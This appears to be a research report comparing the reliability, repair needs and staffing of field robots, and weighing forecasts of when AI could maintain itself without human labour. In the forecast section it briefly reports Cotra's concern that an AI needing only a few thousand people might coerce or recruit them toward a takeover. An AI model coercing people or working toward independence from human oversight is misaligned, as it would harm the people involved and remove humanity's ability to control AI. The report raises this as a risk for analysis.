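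People have also had to stay away from the robot because a two-legged robot may fall if its power is cut, whereas a four-legged one can usually stop where it stands. Abdullahi (2026), in *Agility's New Digit 5 Robot Has $300M in Orders*, describes the next model, which weighs 284 pounds (129 kg) and is meant to work among people without a barrier. Agility plans to give customers early access in the first half of 2027. Until then, each workplace needs room for a protected area, which reduces the advantage of a human-shaped robot.

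Agility's $300 million order book is less firm than it appears. According to GeekWire, the money comes from one undisclosed customer's three-year contract for 1,000 robots and depends on Agility reaching certain milestones. Sankar, an investor, notes in *Agility Robotics* (2026) that the customer will also receive rights to buy Agility shares as the robots arrive.

Paid use has been modest so far. Agility's net sales in 2025 were $1.8 million, and its operating loss was $140 million. Sankar found that 87% of those sales came from selling robots outright, and nearly two-thirds of the revenue came from parties with ties to Agility, including investors. Rental income was included in a services category totalling $213,349, which would rent one robot for only 25 months at the rate planned for the new model. Much of the 65,000 hours therefore probably came from trials, discounted deployments or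 robots that customers had bought.

### What Agility's prices assume about repairs

Agility plans to rent out its next Digit for $8,500 a month, including software and maintenance. Customers who buy one will pay about $200,000, plus $36,000 a year for the same support. The table shows Agility's expected costs for each robot, as Sankar sets them out:

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Parts for one robot at launch | $150,000 |
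| Delivery and installation | $15,000 |
| Software and maintenance over five years | $75,000 |
| Total over five years | $240,000 |

Sankar calculates that renting Digit costs the same per hour as employing a warehouse worker if the robot runs for about 330 hours a month, or two shifts. On a single shift, it costs about $49 an hour, roughly double the cost of a worker. The comparison holds only if Digit works as fast as a person. At half that speed, it would cost twice as much per tote as a worker, even on two shifts.

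Agility's service budget is the best clue to how often it expects Digit to break down. A robot working two shifts runs for almost 4,000 hours a year, and Agility allows about $15,000 a year for software and maintenance. If Digit failed every 20 hours, like the better rescue robots of the early 2000s, it would fail about 200 times a year, leaving about $75 per failure. A technician's visit would cost several times that. At an assumed $500 per repair, the budget covers 30 repairs a year, which requires an MTBF of at least 130 hours. Agility is therefore counting on a much more reliable robot, or on fixing most faults remotely.

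Agility clearly plans to repair robots remotely, though worn joints will still need a site visit. In their conference talk *Reliability Engineering for Hybrid Robot-Cloud Systems* (2026), Agility's engineers Bogle and Corpuz treated the wireless network as a separate source of failure that gets worse as a robot moves around. They ranked quick recovery above preventing failures, and described automated alerts and engineers on call. ROV crews similarly achieve high availability by repairing faults quickly.

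The assumed lifespan of five years is also uncertain. In 2025, Agility wrote $2.8 million off the value of its equipment, most of which was robots deployed with customers. The write-off was about 15% of what the equipment would otherwise have been worth at the end of the year. Sankar suspects that older models were being retired early, although the filing does not list which equipment lost value. Early retirement can mean that a robot has worn out or that a better one is about to replace it. Either way, if a $150,000 robot lasted three years instead of five, its parts would cost $50,000 a year instead of $30,000.

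Agility should be able to calculate an MTBF far more precisely than any academic team. Over 65,000 hours, one failure every 20 hours would add up to 3,250 failures, and one every 130 hours would still add up to 500. But the company had published no independently verified uptime or MTBF by March 2026, according to robotics.press' *Agility Robotics* (2026). That source is weak because it is an anonymous company profile.

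### Figure's robots at BMW

Figure, another American maker, gave a more detailed account of a factory job in *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* (2025). The company reported that its robots had run for more than 1,250 hours at a plant in South Carolina and loaded over 90,000 sheet-metal parts for welding. That is an average of about 150 seconds to load the three parts needed for each car, compared with a target of 84 seconds. Those hours probably include slower early work and waiting, so the robots may have met the target once they were fully set up.

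Figure reported that its robot's hardware failed most often in the forearm. A forearm has to fit motors, electronics and wiring for a moving wrist into a narrow space that is hard to cool. In its next model, the company removed a circuit board and the cables that bent with each movement of the wrist. The account does not give the number of failures or repair hours.

The job was also highly structured, with known parts and a fixed place to put each one. Good performance there shows that a robot's joints can survive repetitive factory work. Replacing a hose inside an unfamiliar machine would require much more of its hands.

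### The dispute over hands and touch

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the robot-vacuum maker iRobot, argues in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025) that today's humanoids will not learn to use their hands as skilfully as people do. He criticises companies that hope to train robots mainly on videos of people working. Such videos show where the fingers go, but not how hard they press or whether an object is beginning to slip.

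Brooks points out that the hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 receptors for light touch, including about 1,000 at each fingertip. He describes an experiment in which a person with numbed fingertips took several times as long to pick up and light a match, even though they could see it. Most robot hands have nothing close to this sense of touch. He adds that AI learned to recognise speech and images only after engineers spent decades working out how to capture and prepare the right data. No one has done comparable work for touch, so he doubts that more video and larger models will be enough.

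The match experiment also offers some support to Brooks's opponents, because the person did eventually light the match. Vision and the remaining senses in the hand made up for much of the lost feeling in the fingertips. Similarly, surgeons sewed tissue for years with teleoperated robots that gave them almost no sense of force, judging the tension from how the tissue moved. Brooks could fairly reply that the surgeons, like the person with the match, had a lifetime of touch to help them interpret what they saw.

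Learned control has produced some dexterity without touch sensors on the fingers. In 2019 OpenAI trained a robot hand in simulation to solve a Rubik's Cube using cameras and other sensors. It succeeded in 60% of attempts with moderately scrambled cubes and 20% with the hardest ones. A robot can also estimate force from the current in its finger motors, though gear friction makes the estimate less accurate for a light touch.

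Tommoro Robotics' 2026 logistics trial, described earlier, gives some support to each side. The better control model went three times as long between interventions as the other, which suggests that better learning can still bring large gains. But it needed help about every two minutes, far too often for unattended work. The trial does not show how many of those interventions better touch would have prevented, since planning and vision can also fail.

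Commercial use has mostly not tested Brooks's claim about tasks where the fingers have to feel what the cameras cannot see, such as seating a connector behind a panel. O'Brien (2026), in *Agility Robotics heads to Wall Street in a $2.5B bet*, describes Digit's hands as more like grippers or claws, which are enough for a tote. At a Beijing robot show in August 2026, humanoids sorted smartphones on a conveyor, which is harder for the fingers, but the objects were identical and the place was prepared. Such jobs show that robots can be useful without human dexterity.

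Some makers are already adding touch sensors. Figure says the fingertips of its latest robot can detect a force equal to the weight of three grams. If such sensors help, both sides may be partly right, with learned control performing the task and touch supplying data that video lacks. The sensors would also put more delicate parts and wiring at the end of the arm, close to the forearm, which was the part that failed most often at BMW. A fair trial would run the same hand on the same repair task for several hundred hours, with the touch sensors switched on for half of them, and count dropped parts and broken fingers.

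## What the six records have in common and where they differ

Robots in all six records depend on people, but for different kinds of work. A crew repairs a remotely operated underwater vehicle (ROV) on deck, while a Mars rover, which nobody can repair, needs a team to plan its day. Operators also count different events, so Curiosity's metres between stops can't be converted into a rescue robot's hours between breakdowns, and a fair comparison has to keep each figure in its own unit.

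### The records side by side

One of the largest sets of mission reports comes from Sentry, an autonomous underwater vehicle (AUV) that the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution uses to survey the deep sea. Thierauf and Scheutz, in *What Matters for Designing Reliable Systems*, examined 445 of its dives, totalling about 5,400 hours. Something departed from the plan on 192 dives (43%), but only 24 (5.4%) were aborted. That is one affected dive per 28 hours and one aborted dive per 225 hours.

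For the shorter interval, the researchers also counted bad weather and planning mistakes, so it is not a mean time between failures (MTBF). They had two language models sort the written dive reports and settled the disagreements themselves. The models disagreed on almost a third of the detailed classifications, so another team might get somewhat different counts.

| Record | Typical interval | Who repairs it, and where | People per machine | Cost | Evidence |
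|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue and military robots | 6 to 20 hours between failures; 24 in one follow-up | The crew on the spot, or a workshop | 2 at the World Trade Center; 1.3 in a 2022 trial | Unknown | Systematic, but most of it over 20 years old |
| Fukushima robots | Unknown | Workers outside the containment vessel; a teleoperated manipulator for some parts | Unknown | Unknown | Reports on a few one-off machines |
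| Mars rovers | 338 m between driving faults (Curiosity) | Nobody; engineers on Earth change the commands | About 58 in one of several teams (Perseverance) | $247,000 a day (Perseverance) | Complete log of one rover's drives over seven years |
| ROVs | Unknown; 99% uptime | The crew, on deck | 3 per shift | $11,210 a day, without a ship | Company figures, no count of failures |
| AUVs and gliders | 225 hours between aborted dives (Sentry); 1.6 to 8.6 years at sea between losses (gliders) | Technicians, after recovery | Unknown | Unknown | Many missions, few types of vehicle |
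| Driverless mine trucks | Unknown | Mechanics at the mine | Unknown | Unknown | Large fleets, mostly company claims |
| Legged robots | 2.5 minutes between interventions in forests; 1 to 3 hours of mission time on inspection rounds | Researchers on site | 2 in forests | Unknown | Detailed logs of about 35 hours |
| Humanoids at work | Unknown | The maker's staff, remotely where possible | Unknown | $8,500 a month (planned rent for Digit) | Company statements |

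The costs, like the intervals, are not comparable. Perseverance's budget covers science as well as driving, Oceaneering's price includes its profit, and the planned rent for Digit excludes the cost of supervising the robot.

Staffing figures are especially scarce. Skillings reports one company's claim that a single remote operator can supervise about 100 driverless trucks, but that ratio leaves out mechanics, road crews and network staff. In the hypothetical 40-truck mine described earlier, applying that ratio would cut the number of people on duty only from 37 to about 35.

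In a broader comparison in 2018, Kunze and colleagues rated each domain on features such as how much the surroundings vary and how serious a failure would be. They rated space low on variation and high on seriousness of failure, and service robots in homes and offices the opposite. Yet they listed deployments lasting years in both domains, including Opportunity in space and an office robot called CoBot.

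That similarity is misleading. *The STRANDS Project* points out that CoBot could not charge itself, so even an extremely long run would have lasted hours rather than days. Its years of service were made up of many short runs, with people looking after it in between. Kunze and colleagues also rated the domains by judgement rather than collecting failure rates, so their survey can suggest explanations but not test them.

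### How far people prepared the site

A prepared site removes many of the surprises that stop a robot. Skillings attributes the results of driverless haulage to the design of the whole site, not just the trucks. Legged robots show a similar effect on a small scale, needing help far less often on mapped inspection rounds than in forests. At Fukushima, a crane moved tonnes of intact fuel from an orderly storage pool, while the debris trials retrieved less than a gram.

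Preparation does less to protect the machine itself. Figure's humanoids at BMW handled known parts in fixed places, but their forearms still broke down. Preparation also creates work elsewhere. Skillings notes that if driverless trucks make more trips, road maintenance or fuelling may become the bottleneck.

Mars and the open ocean don't fit this explanation, because robots have worked in both for months or years though nobody prepared either place. However, an unprepared place can still be predictable. On Mars, for example, no parked vehicles or new undergrowth block a rover's path. How often a robot encounters unexpected conditions may therefore matter more than whether people prepared the place.

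The robot's design matters too. Kunze and colleagues describe a wave glider, a wave-propelled vehicle that covered 7,400 km in 221 days. They note that gliders are relatively simple, low-powered robots. A humanoid has many more joints that can fail, even on a well-prepared floor.

### Whether a mechanic can reach the robot

A breakdown is often just a delay when a mechanic is nearby, as with the failures that crews in two of Carlson's sources could repair on the spot. But an operator can lose the whole robot if the same kind of fault happens under an ice shelf or inside a reactor.

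Access to people alone does not keep a robot running. The rescue robots that Carlson and colleagues followed were usually within reach of people, yet they were available only 54% of the time, with a mean time between failures of 24 hours. At that failure rate, matching the ROVs' 99% availability would have required repairs to take about 15 minutes each, but a university's robot may wait days for a part.

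Builders have more reason to make a robot dependable if nobody can reach it, but they don't always succeed. TEPCO abandoned several robots inside the Fukushima reactors, and Autosub2 disappeared under Antarctic ice.

Thierauf and Scheutz found Carlson's distinction between repairable and unrepairable faults unsuitable for their purposes, because a robot in the deep sea or in someone's home may have no expert nearby. They want the robot to recognise a fault, work around it if possible and otherwise fail safely. Engineers on Earth already do much of this for the Mars rovers, which is one reason a rover can keep working after some of its parts fail.

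### What a failure costs

Reliability costs money, so it makes sense to buy more of it where a failure would be expensive. *Planning to Fail*, a thesis on predicting mobile robot reliability, argues for robots that are "just reliable enough" to complete their mission. Many owners can accept some failures for a lower price, but a planetary mission needs a failure probability very near zero.

The extremes fit this explanation well. NASA paid about $2.4 billion for a rover that has to last for years, while a Ukrainian supply robot that survives seven or eight missions would gain little from a gearbox built to last ten years.

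Operators are also more cautious when failures are expensive, so their robots stop more often. Rover staff rely on expert judgement to set the limits that end a drive, according to *The Importance of Adaptive Decision-Making for Autonomous Long-Range Planetary Surface Mobility* (2024). Rankin and colleagues report that Curiosity once stopped because it tilted 12.3 degrees on a drive with a limit of 12, although the standard limit is 30. Planners had expected no more than 8 degrees, so the tilt meant that something differed from the simulation. Frequent stops like this help a rover last longer, but they make it look unreliable in a count of interventions.

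The Fukushima record is harder to explain by the consequences of failure. TEPCO had strong reasons to avoid a breakdown, but it had only one robotic arm to learn from, and that arm developed faults before it entered the reactor.

### How many identical machines share the cost

A maker of many identical robots can spread the cost of testing, keep spare parts in stock and find faults that might never appear on a single robot. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) reports 30 faults on 22 robots in a fleet of 96, over 9,834 episodes of work. A team with one of those robots, picked at random, would have had a 77% chance of seeing no fault. The nine hardware faults occurred on only six robots, so a few units may account for much of the repair work.

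Driverless trucks and ROVs, which both run in large fleets, are at least consistent with this explanation. The Spray team also lost fewer gliders as it gained experience.

A large fleet is neither sufficient nor necessary for reliability. The US Army had thousands of ground robots by 2010, but most reportedly still failed at least once every 20 hours. NASA has never had more than a few rovers, but it carried lessons from one mission to the next in a Mars campaign that Ono and colleagues put at 22 missions. Experience seems to help only if engineers record the faults and have the resources to change the design.

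The four explanations tend to occur together, so six records are too few to separate them. A large iron ore mine, for example, has prepared roads, a workshop and dozens or hundreds of similar trucks. The clearest contrast is the Mars rovers, which have no prepared ground, no mechanic and almost no machines of the same design. Of the four explanations, only the cost of failure can explain why the rovers last so long, though light use helps too.

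### Failures of judgement and failures of hardware

Better judgement could prevent or fix some failures by choosing a different route, diagnosing the fault correctly or changing a command. Other failures require a new part or a person to work on the machine by hand. The table groups the reported events by remedy where the sources allow.

| Record | Judgement, commands or a restart | New parts or hands |
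|---|---|---|
| Curiosity, 63 driving faults | All 63 | None |
| Spot at the test facility, 13 serious or fatal interventions | All 13 | None |
| ANYmal in forests, 67 interventions | Apparently all | None reported |
| Fleet of 96 robots, 30 faults | Probably 19 (63%) | Probably 9 (30%) |
| European gliders, 63 missions ended early | Unknown | Probably about 30 (48%) |
| Underground loaders, all stops | Unknown | Probably at least 21.5% |
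| Rescue and military robots | Unknown | Unknown |
| Fukushima robots, ROVs, mine trucks and humanoids | Unknown | Unknown |

The division for the fleet of 96 follows the initial cause of each fault. Nineteen faults began in a computer or the network, and nine began in the chassis, joints, battery or sensors. The other two robots were not ready, for example because someone had left them switched off. The glider estimate combines leaks, power faults and broken buoyancy pumps. The loader estimate includes only faults in the machine, although many of the other stops, such as those caused by boulders, also needed physical work.

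Hardware matters more than the first three rows suggest. Nobody can replace parts on Mars, so a robot that needs a new part loses an ability instead of being repaired, as happened when the helicopter Ingenuity damaged its rotor blades. Staniaszek and colleagues cleared all 13 of Spot's more serious problems without new parts, but the legged robots moved for too few hours to reveal much wear.

In 43 of Curiosity's 63 faults (68%), the rover had met difficult ground or crossed a limit that people had set for the drive. Better routes or limits might have prevented many of these stops, and in one case the planners had set the limits on the rover's heading incorrectly. Five drives ended because the cameras found too few features on the ground to track the rover's movement. Eight faults involved a stalled or overloaded motor, and two more drives never started because a motor had stalled on the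 previous drive. Most of the remaining five faults were commands that timed out.

Software changes can sometimes remedy hardware faults. An electrical short in Curiosity's generator prevented five drives, until engineers changed a setting so that the driving and steering motors would ignore such shorts. On Sentry's 510th dive, a methane sensor attached to the outside created so much drag that the vehicle wandered off its survey lines at speeds above 0.6 metres a second. The operators decided to run the following surveys more slowly.

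Conversely, a poor choice of route can leave a robot stuck in mud, and someone then has to pull it out with a rope. Better judgement could have prevented this, but it may not be enough to free the robot once it is stuck.

The older studies of ground robots do not show how common each type is. In Carlson and Murphy's sources, the main cause of failure was sometimes the effectors and sometimes the control system. A broken track needs physical repair, but a failed control system may need either a restart or a new circuit board. Thierauf and Scheutz found that hardware was the most common source of trouble on Sentry but accounted for less than half of the cases. They do not give exact shares for hardware, software, the environment and human error.

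A count of events also does not show how long each one lasts. The computer and network faults in the fleet of 96 lasted a median of 15 minutes, whereas TEPCO's arm entered the reactor about nine weeks after the company reported a stuck brake. Better judgement could therefore prevent most of a robot's interruptions and still leave much of its downtime.

### Routine work first, recovery later

Operators have usually automated the routine part of field work first. Perseverance finds its own path on most drives, but Ono and colleagues note that people still have to do extensive work to recover a rover from a sand trap. Staff on Earth also check Perseverance's arm movements for possible collisions. Driverless trucks haul ore, but when one stops, someone has to investigate. *Building Forest Inventories with Autonomous Legged Robots* reports that ANYmal found its own way through forests except when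 a person had to take over, usually for less than five metres.

Engineers automate the routine part first partly because it repeats. They can test a truck on the same haul road thousands of times, but each stranded truck may be stuck in a different way. Thierauf and Scheutz observe that robots often have fixed responses for the failures their developers anticipated and none for other failures.

People also choose work that suits the software. Early in Perseverance's mission, its team took a longer route around a rugged formation called Séítah because they expected autonomous navigation to make the detour faster. The rover's high share of autonomous driving therefore depends partly on people finding ground its software can handle.

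ROVs and the Fukushima robots fit only half of the pattern, because people handle the faults but also do most of the routine steering. This has begun to change underwater, where Oceaneering has used its partly autonomous Freedom vehicle commercially in West Africa. None of the six records includes a case where operators automated repair but left the routine work to people.

Sentry is the strongest counterexample. Of the 192 dives that departed from the plan, 168 (88%) still achieved their main objectives. Some of the vehicle's software processes crashed and restarted automatically, so a robot can take over some kinds of recovery, at least for faults that its developers expected. Thierauf and Scheutz credit both the vehicle and its operators but do not count the cases that each resolved, so it is unclear how much of Sentry's success came from automatic recovery.

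These records contain no comparable exception for physical repair. The closest is the manipulator that changes the cameras and tools on the robotic arm at Fukushima, but people control it remotely.

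## Forecasts of how long human physical labour stays necessary

Field robots still depend on people for physical repairs, and forecasters disagree by decades about how long this will last. Some expect AI systems to build and maintain their own robots within about ten years, while others think it will take half a century or may never happen. They disagree partly because they use "necessary" to mean different things.

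### Three meanings of "necessary"

In the strictest sense, human labour is necessary if no machine can do the task. No robot in the field records could do a mine mechanic's whole job, for example.

Human labour can also be necessary in the weaker sense that machines could do the task but people are cheaper. By Sankar's figures, the humanoid robot Digit costs about twice as much per hour as a warehouse worker if it runs for only one shift. A warehouse might therefore keep its staff even if Digit did the job perfectly.

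People could still be worth employing even if robots were better at everything. Economists explain this with comparative advantage, an idea from trade theory. Suppose that in an hour a robot can replace six motors or sort 12 crates of parts, while a person can replace one motor or sort six crates. The robot gives up half a motor replacement for each crate it sorts, while the person gives up only a sixth of one. As long as robots are scarce, the robot should replace motors and the person should sort crates.

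However, comparative advantage does not guarantee a living wage. The person sorts half as fast as the robot, so if a robot costs $10 an hour, an employer has no reason to pay the person more than $5 an hour. If frequent repairs doubled the robot's cost, the limit would rise to $10. Cheap, durable robots could push wages below what a person needs to live on.

Finally, a law may require a human inspector, or a patient may prefer a human carer. Preferences can fade as machines improve, but someone who believes a person should do a job regardless of the result has no reason to change their mind. Few people feel this strongly about who digs ore or replaces a gearbox.

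Self-sufficient AI means AI systems with enough machines and infrastructure to maintain and expand themselves without human work. The term concerns only the strictest sense in which human labour is "necessary". AI could become self-sufficient while millions of people still had jobs because they cost less than machines or because customers preferred them. Most people could also lose their jobs while the economy still depended on a few million mechanics.

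### The forecasts of Cotra and Lee

Ajeya Cotra works at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. In *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), she proposed self-sufficiency as a clearer milestone than "artificial general intelligence". AI systems would be self-sufficient if they could keep growing their own population after every human had died. Cotra considered self-sufficiency plausible within five to ten years.

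She later debated the forecast with Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI. In Cotra and Lee's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra puts the chance of self-sufficient AI within ten years at more than 50%, while Lee puts the chance within 20 years at less than 10%. His median is 50 years, and he sees a 10 to 20% chance that it will never happen. Neither forecast comes from a formal model. Cotra expects AI's general intelligence to improve rapidly and companies to automate physical work and software at the same time. Lee relies on his experience writing about robots, which have usually taken longer than people expected.

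### Brains, bodies and repair

Manufacturers already make tens of thousands of humanoid robots, but Cotra thinks the robots' "brains" probably limit their usefulness more than their bodies do, as she believes was true of driverless cars. If so, better software could quickly make existing robots much more useful.

Lee thinks robots' bodies are inadequate too. Like Brooks, he doubts that robot hands are good enough, but he also stresses energy use, reliability and the cost of repair. A human body can work for decades, whereas a prototype robot may run for an hour or two per charge and need repair after a few days. Even with very capable software, a robot that went back to the factory every week with a worn elbow motor would not be worth buying.

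The field records give some support to both the view that hardware is the main problem and the view that software is. People cleared Curiosity's driving faults and Spot's more serious problems at the test facility without new parts, whereas roughly half of the European glider missions that ended early probably needed new parts or manual work. Hardware wear shows up only after long use, so short trials tend to make software look like the main problem.

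Lee accepts that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could still do most tasks, perhaps after people redesigned the world's machines with bigger knobs. Mining companies have done something similar by rebuilding roads for driverless trucks. However, the redesign would take a great deal of physical labour, at least some of it human.

Cotra counts maintenance among the jobs that general-purpose robots will learn, so robots would repair each other. This is reasonable, since a robot that could do all human physical work could also replace a motor. But the robots would have to make repairs faster than the fleet wore out, and Cotra does not estimate how often they would break down or how much of their time repairs would take.

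### Tacit knowledge

Some of what a mechanic knows has never been written down. To show how much this tacit knowledge matters, Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears but the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the chip factories, because thousands of workers in Taiwan know things like which settings keep a particular machine from causing a problem.

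Cotra replies that companies may train AI systems on those workers' tasks before any such crisis, because automating the tasks is profitable. Cotra adds that the systems may also become good enough at learning that they could pick up a job by reading the textbooks, doing the work badly at first and improving by trial and error.

They also disagree about how strong the profit motive is. Lee suspects that chip factories have already automated most routine work and keep people mainly to fix problems, so replacing them would save wages but might not produce more chips. Cotra answers that demand for AI chips is already straining TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of them, so anything that helps build and staff new factories would be valuable. Lee agrees that new factories would be profitable, but thinks expertise may be the hardest thing to move to another country.

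Underwater gliders offer some evidence that operators' experience matters. Spray's developers lost far fewer gliders per year at sea than laboratories that had bought theirs, probably in large part because the developers knew their own machine.

The Perseverance drives planned by Claude suggest that an AI can quickly learn some of what experts know if people have recorded it. Engineers had logged the rover's drives in detail, but a technician who can tell by feel that a valve is about to stick may have left no record of how.

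Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, asked about the thousands of less profitable jobs further up the supply chain, from mining to logistics. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to learn many of these at once, much as language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing from the same broad training. The comparison is weaker because there is less data on physical work than there is writing.

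### How many people would be enough

An AI-run economy could become mostly automated long before it was self-sufficient. Cotra describes a weaker milestone in which millions of robots do most of the work and a thousand unskilled people do the rest, wearing cameras and earpieces so that an AI can direct them. Lee thinks that AI could direct human workers in this way a decade or more before robots could replace them, but that it would need tens of millions of them.

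His reason is that the work is spread across many places. A robot may do 99% of the work at a mine in Chile, but someone has to be there for the other 1%. The same applies to logging, climbing telephone poles and crawling under buildings to connect cables. If a supply chain had 100,000 sites and each needed one person on duty around the clock, it would employ about 440,000 people, even if they had little to do. Reducing that number to a thousand would require far fewer sites, or robots that could handle almost every site alone.

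Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people. She wants researchers to map every step of AI production and track how that number falls. She thinks this is important for judging the risk of an AI takeover, because a system that needed only a few thousand people might be able to coerce or recruit them.

Cotra also distinguishes three levels of automation by asking what would happen if people stopped working in a sector:

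| Milestone | Effect of removing all the people |
|---|---|
| Adequacy | Output collapses but does not stop |
| Parity | Output falls by less than it would without the machines |
| Supremacy | Output rises |

She applies these levels to AI research and to AI production, which includes chip factories, their suppliers and power plants. She expects AI research to reach adequacy within a couple of years, parity about two years later and supremacy within another year. Production would follow, mainly through deploying AI widely enough and building enough robots. On that schedule, research could take half of her ten years, leaving about five for most of the physical work.

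Self-sufficiency is closest to adequacy in production. Adequacy allows slow and wasteful output, so robots that broke down often could still qualify if they kept one another running, while supremacy would require far better machines.

### Routes that bypass robots

Cotra suggests that AI might become self-sufficient without depending on metal robots if highly intelligent systems directed people and robots in biology laboratories to create tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Such machines might not need mechanics, because they could grow their own replacements.

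Lee doesn't rule this out, but thinks it might take decades. He compares it to flight, where engineers can build aircraft that outperform birds in many ways but are nowhere near building one with a bird's energy efficiency and ability to land on a branch. Similarly, no manufactured hand can heal a cut on its own finger.

Records of robot breakdowns cannot settle this question. Cotra finds it hard to give the biological route a very low probability, so some of the gap between her forecast and Lee's would remain even if they agreed completely about robots.

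### Sidewalk robots and Waymo as analogies

Lee's main analogy is Starship Technologies, whose delivery robots are boxes on wheels that travel at about four miles an hour. He saw them at George Mason University about six years before the debate and wrote that they seemed about to spread everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but most places still don't have its robots. He suspects that repairs, human support and low profit margins slowed their spread, though he admits he doesn't know exactly why.

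Starship's 2026 record supports his point about speed. *Delivery Robots Abandon College Campuses Like A Failed Military Occupation* (King, 2026) reports that the company started at George Mason in 2019, expanded to more than 60 campuses, and announced in June 2026 that it would leave them and move its 1,200 robots to cities. If the whole fleet had been on campuses, each would have had at most 20 robots on average. Starship Technologies (2026) described the move as a shift in focus to grocery chains and hot food. Seven years after a successful launch, the company was still looking for the best market for a very simple robot.

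The record contains less evidence that repairs were the obstacle. Starship's announcement concerned its customers, and delivery robots have also run into trouble with the public. וולמן (2026), in *שליחות קטלנית 2026*, reports that San Francisco has restricted delivery robots and Toronto has taken them off its pavements, while they are popular in China, Japan and South Korea. iXBT.com's *«Убирайтесь с нашей улицы»* (2026) reports that people in Sheffield vandalised Starship's robots, although the company said its trial there had ended as planned. TechRadar's *Deliveroo says its first robot deliveries will hit 5 UK cities soon* reports that Deliveroo still plans to use robots in five British cities but expects human riders to remain involved in most orders.

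Starship's record is a better guide to how slowly robots spread through public places than to how quickly a company could automate its own site. Inside a chip factory, for example, robots would not bother pedestrians or face bans from a city council.

Lee's other analogy is Waymo, the driverless taxi company. He says its software handled about 99% of cases correctly ten years ago, but nobody could predict when it would reach 99.99%. That improvement means making errors a hundred times rarer. Even now that the technology works, he expects Waymo to need years to build enough cars and win approval.

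Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week by November 2026, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. But that month California barred its cars from freeways after several drove into a construction closure, and the company paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. Roadworks had turned a road the cars otherwise handled well into a small unstructured environment.

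Waymo's progress supports Lee's claim that the last rare cases take a long time to solve. It also supports Cotra's claim that software was the bottleneck, because the cars became useful without a new kind of body. But the comparison may make the prospects for humanoids look better than they are. Before Waymo arrived, carmakers had spent a century making cars durable, and every city had mechanics. Humanoids need better software and better bodies at the same time, and they have no existing repair trade.

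### From directed workers to robot factories

*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, describes how physical production might speed up once AI can do all cognitive work. Forethought calls it a rough note and does not say when this would start. It expects people to do more physical work at first, because their cognitive work will no longer be worth much.

In the opening stage, AI directs human workers through phones or other sensors and reorganises whole firms. Forethought estimates the gain by multiplying three factors:

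| Source of the gain | Increase in output |
|---|---|
| More productive workers | about 2 times |
| Better-run organisations | about 3 times |
| Office workers moving to manual jobs | about 2 times |
| Total | about 10 times |

A summary of the same argument, *The industrial explosion*, suggests that this could happen within a few years. The estimate relies on studies showing that the best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average, and the best firms about three times the average. But the best firms may do well partly because they employ the best workers and own better equipment, so multiplying these figures could count some of the gain twice. Extra workers also need tools, so doubling a mine's staff without adding excavators would not double its output.

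The next stage begins when robots and other machines replace the remaining workers. A network of factories then makes the parts, the machines that make the parts, and more factories, so no single robot has to copy itself. Forethought measures the pace by how long the number of robots takes to double. The latest doubling took six years, but Forethought estimates that robots that could build more robots without human labour would initially double in number in about one year.

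It reaches this figure in two ways. The first compares the output of American factories with the value of their equipment. In 2022 the factories added value equal to about half the value of their physical capital, so they could replace all of it in about two years if they made nothing else. Forethought thinks better management by AI could make this two to four times faster.

The second method is to estimate how soon a humanoid robot could pay for itself. A manual worker in the United States earns about $40,000 a year. Forethought assumes that a robot could work three times as many hours and be twice as productive per hour, so it would earn $240,000 a year. At a cost of $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. Having to build new factories raises the doubling time to between one and two years, and removing the cost of human cognitive work lowers it to about a year or less.

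Agility's figures imply a much longer payback period. Its next Digit will cost about $200,000, plus $36,000 a year for software and maintenance. If it did the work of one person on each of two shifts, it would earn $80,000 a year, or $44,000 after those annual costs, and take about four and a half years to pay for itself. That assumption is optimistic because Digit mostly moves totes, but a mass-produced robot might cost far less.

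Forethought's own estimate of the doubling time also varies, from "on the order of a year" in the main text to "a few years, rather than months or decades" at the end of the appendix.

Neither calculation includes a robot breakdown rate or lifespan. The factory method captures some wear indirectly, because real factories lose time to breakdowns and pay people to fix them. The humanoid method assumes the robot works day and night. The table shows how wear would change the doubling time if, each year, a fleet built as many new robots as it had at the start and a fixed share wore out.

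| Average life of a robot | Net growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| No wear | 100% | 1 year |
| 5 years | 80% | 1.2 years |
| 3 years | 67% | 1.4 years |
| 2 years | 50% | 1.7 years |
| 1 year | None | Never |

If robots last five years, as Agility assumes, wear barely slows the growth, but downtime slows it more. Robots that lasted five years but were fit to work only 54% of the time, like the rescue robots in Carlson's later study, would take about 2.4 years to double in number. Forethought's estimate can therefore hold even if the robots are mediocre, but only if they can do all of the building and repair work themselves.

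Forethought expects the number of robots to grow faster as manufacturers gain experience. Based on how costs have fallen in other industries, it estimates that the growth rate would double after the number of robots had doubled one to five times. If the first doubling took a year and the growth rate doubled after every three doublings, the number of robots could grow a billionfold in about six years. If the first doubling took three years, it would take about 18 years.

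In the final stage, very small machines would do the building. Forethought suggests that doubling times could eventually fall to days or weeks, since fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. A reader of *The industrial explosion* objected that a solar-powered factory cannot copy itself before its panels have collected the energy to make the copy. Today's solar panels take roughly a year to generate the energy used to make them, so doubling in weeks would require far better panels or another source of power.

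### How many robots factories could build

Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, ask how quickly production could grow if robots could suddenly do most manual jobs. Their report for the research group Epoch AI is more cautious than Forethought's because they assume that people run the factories, and they mostly leave out robots building robots.

Denain and Rivière estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and that output was doubling every six months. On that trend, manufacturers should have made about 21,000 in the first half of 2026. The three lowest shipment counts for that period, from 19,100 to nearly 25,000, are close to this figure, and the others are higher. Extending the trend would give about 75 million humanoids a year in 2031. They do not trust this number, because output started from a tiny base and most buyers want humanoids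 for research or marketing.

The scarcest parts are precision gearboxes called reducers, which turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into slow, strong movement. A typical humanoid in the analysis needs six planetary reducers. Manufacturers make about three million of these a year, enough for 500,000 humanoids if humanoid makers bought them all.

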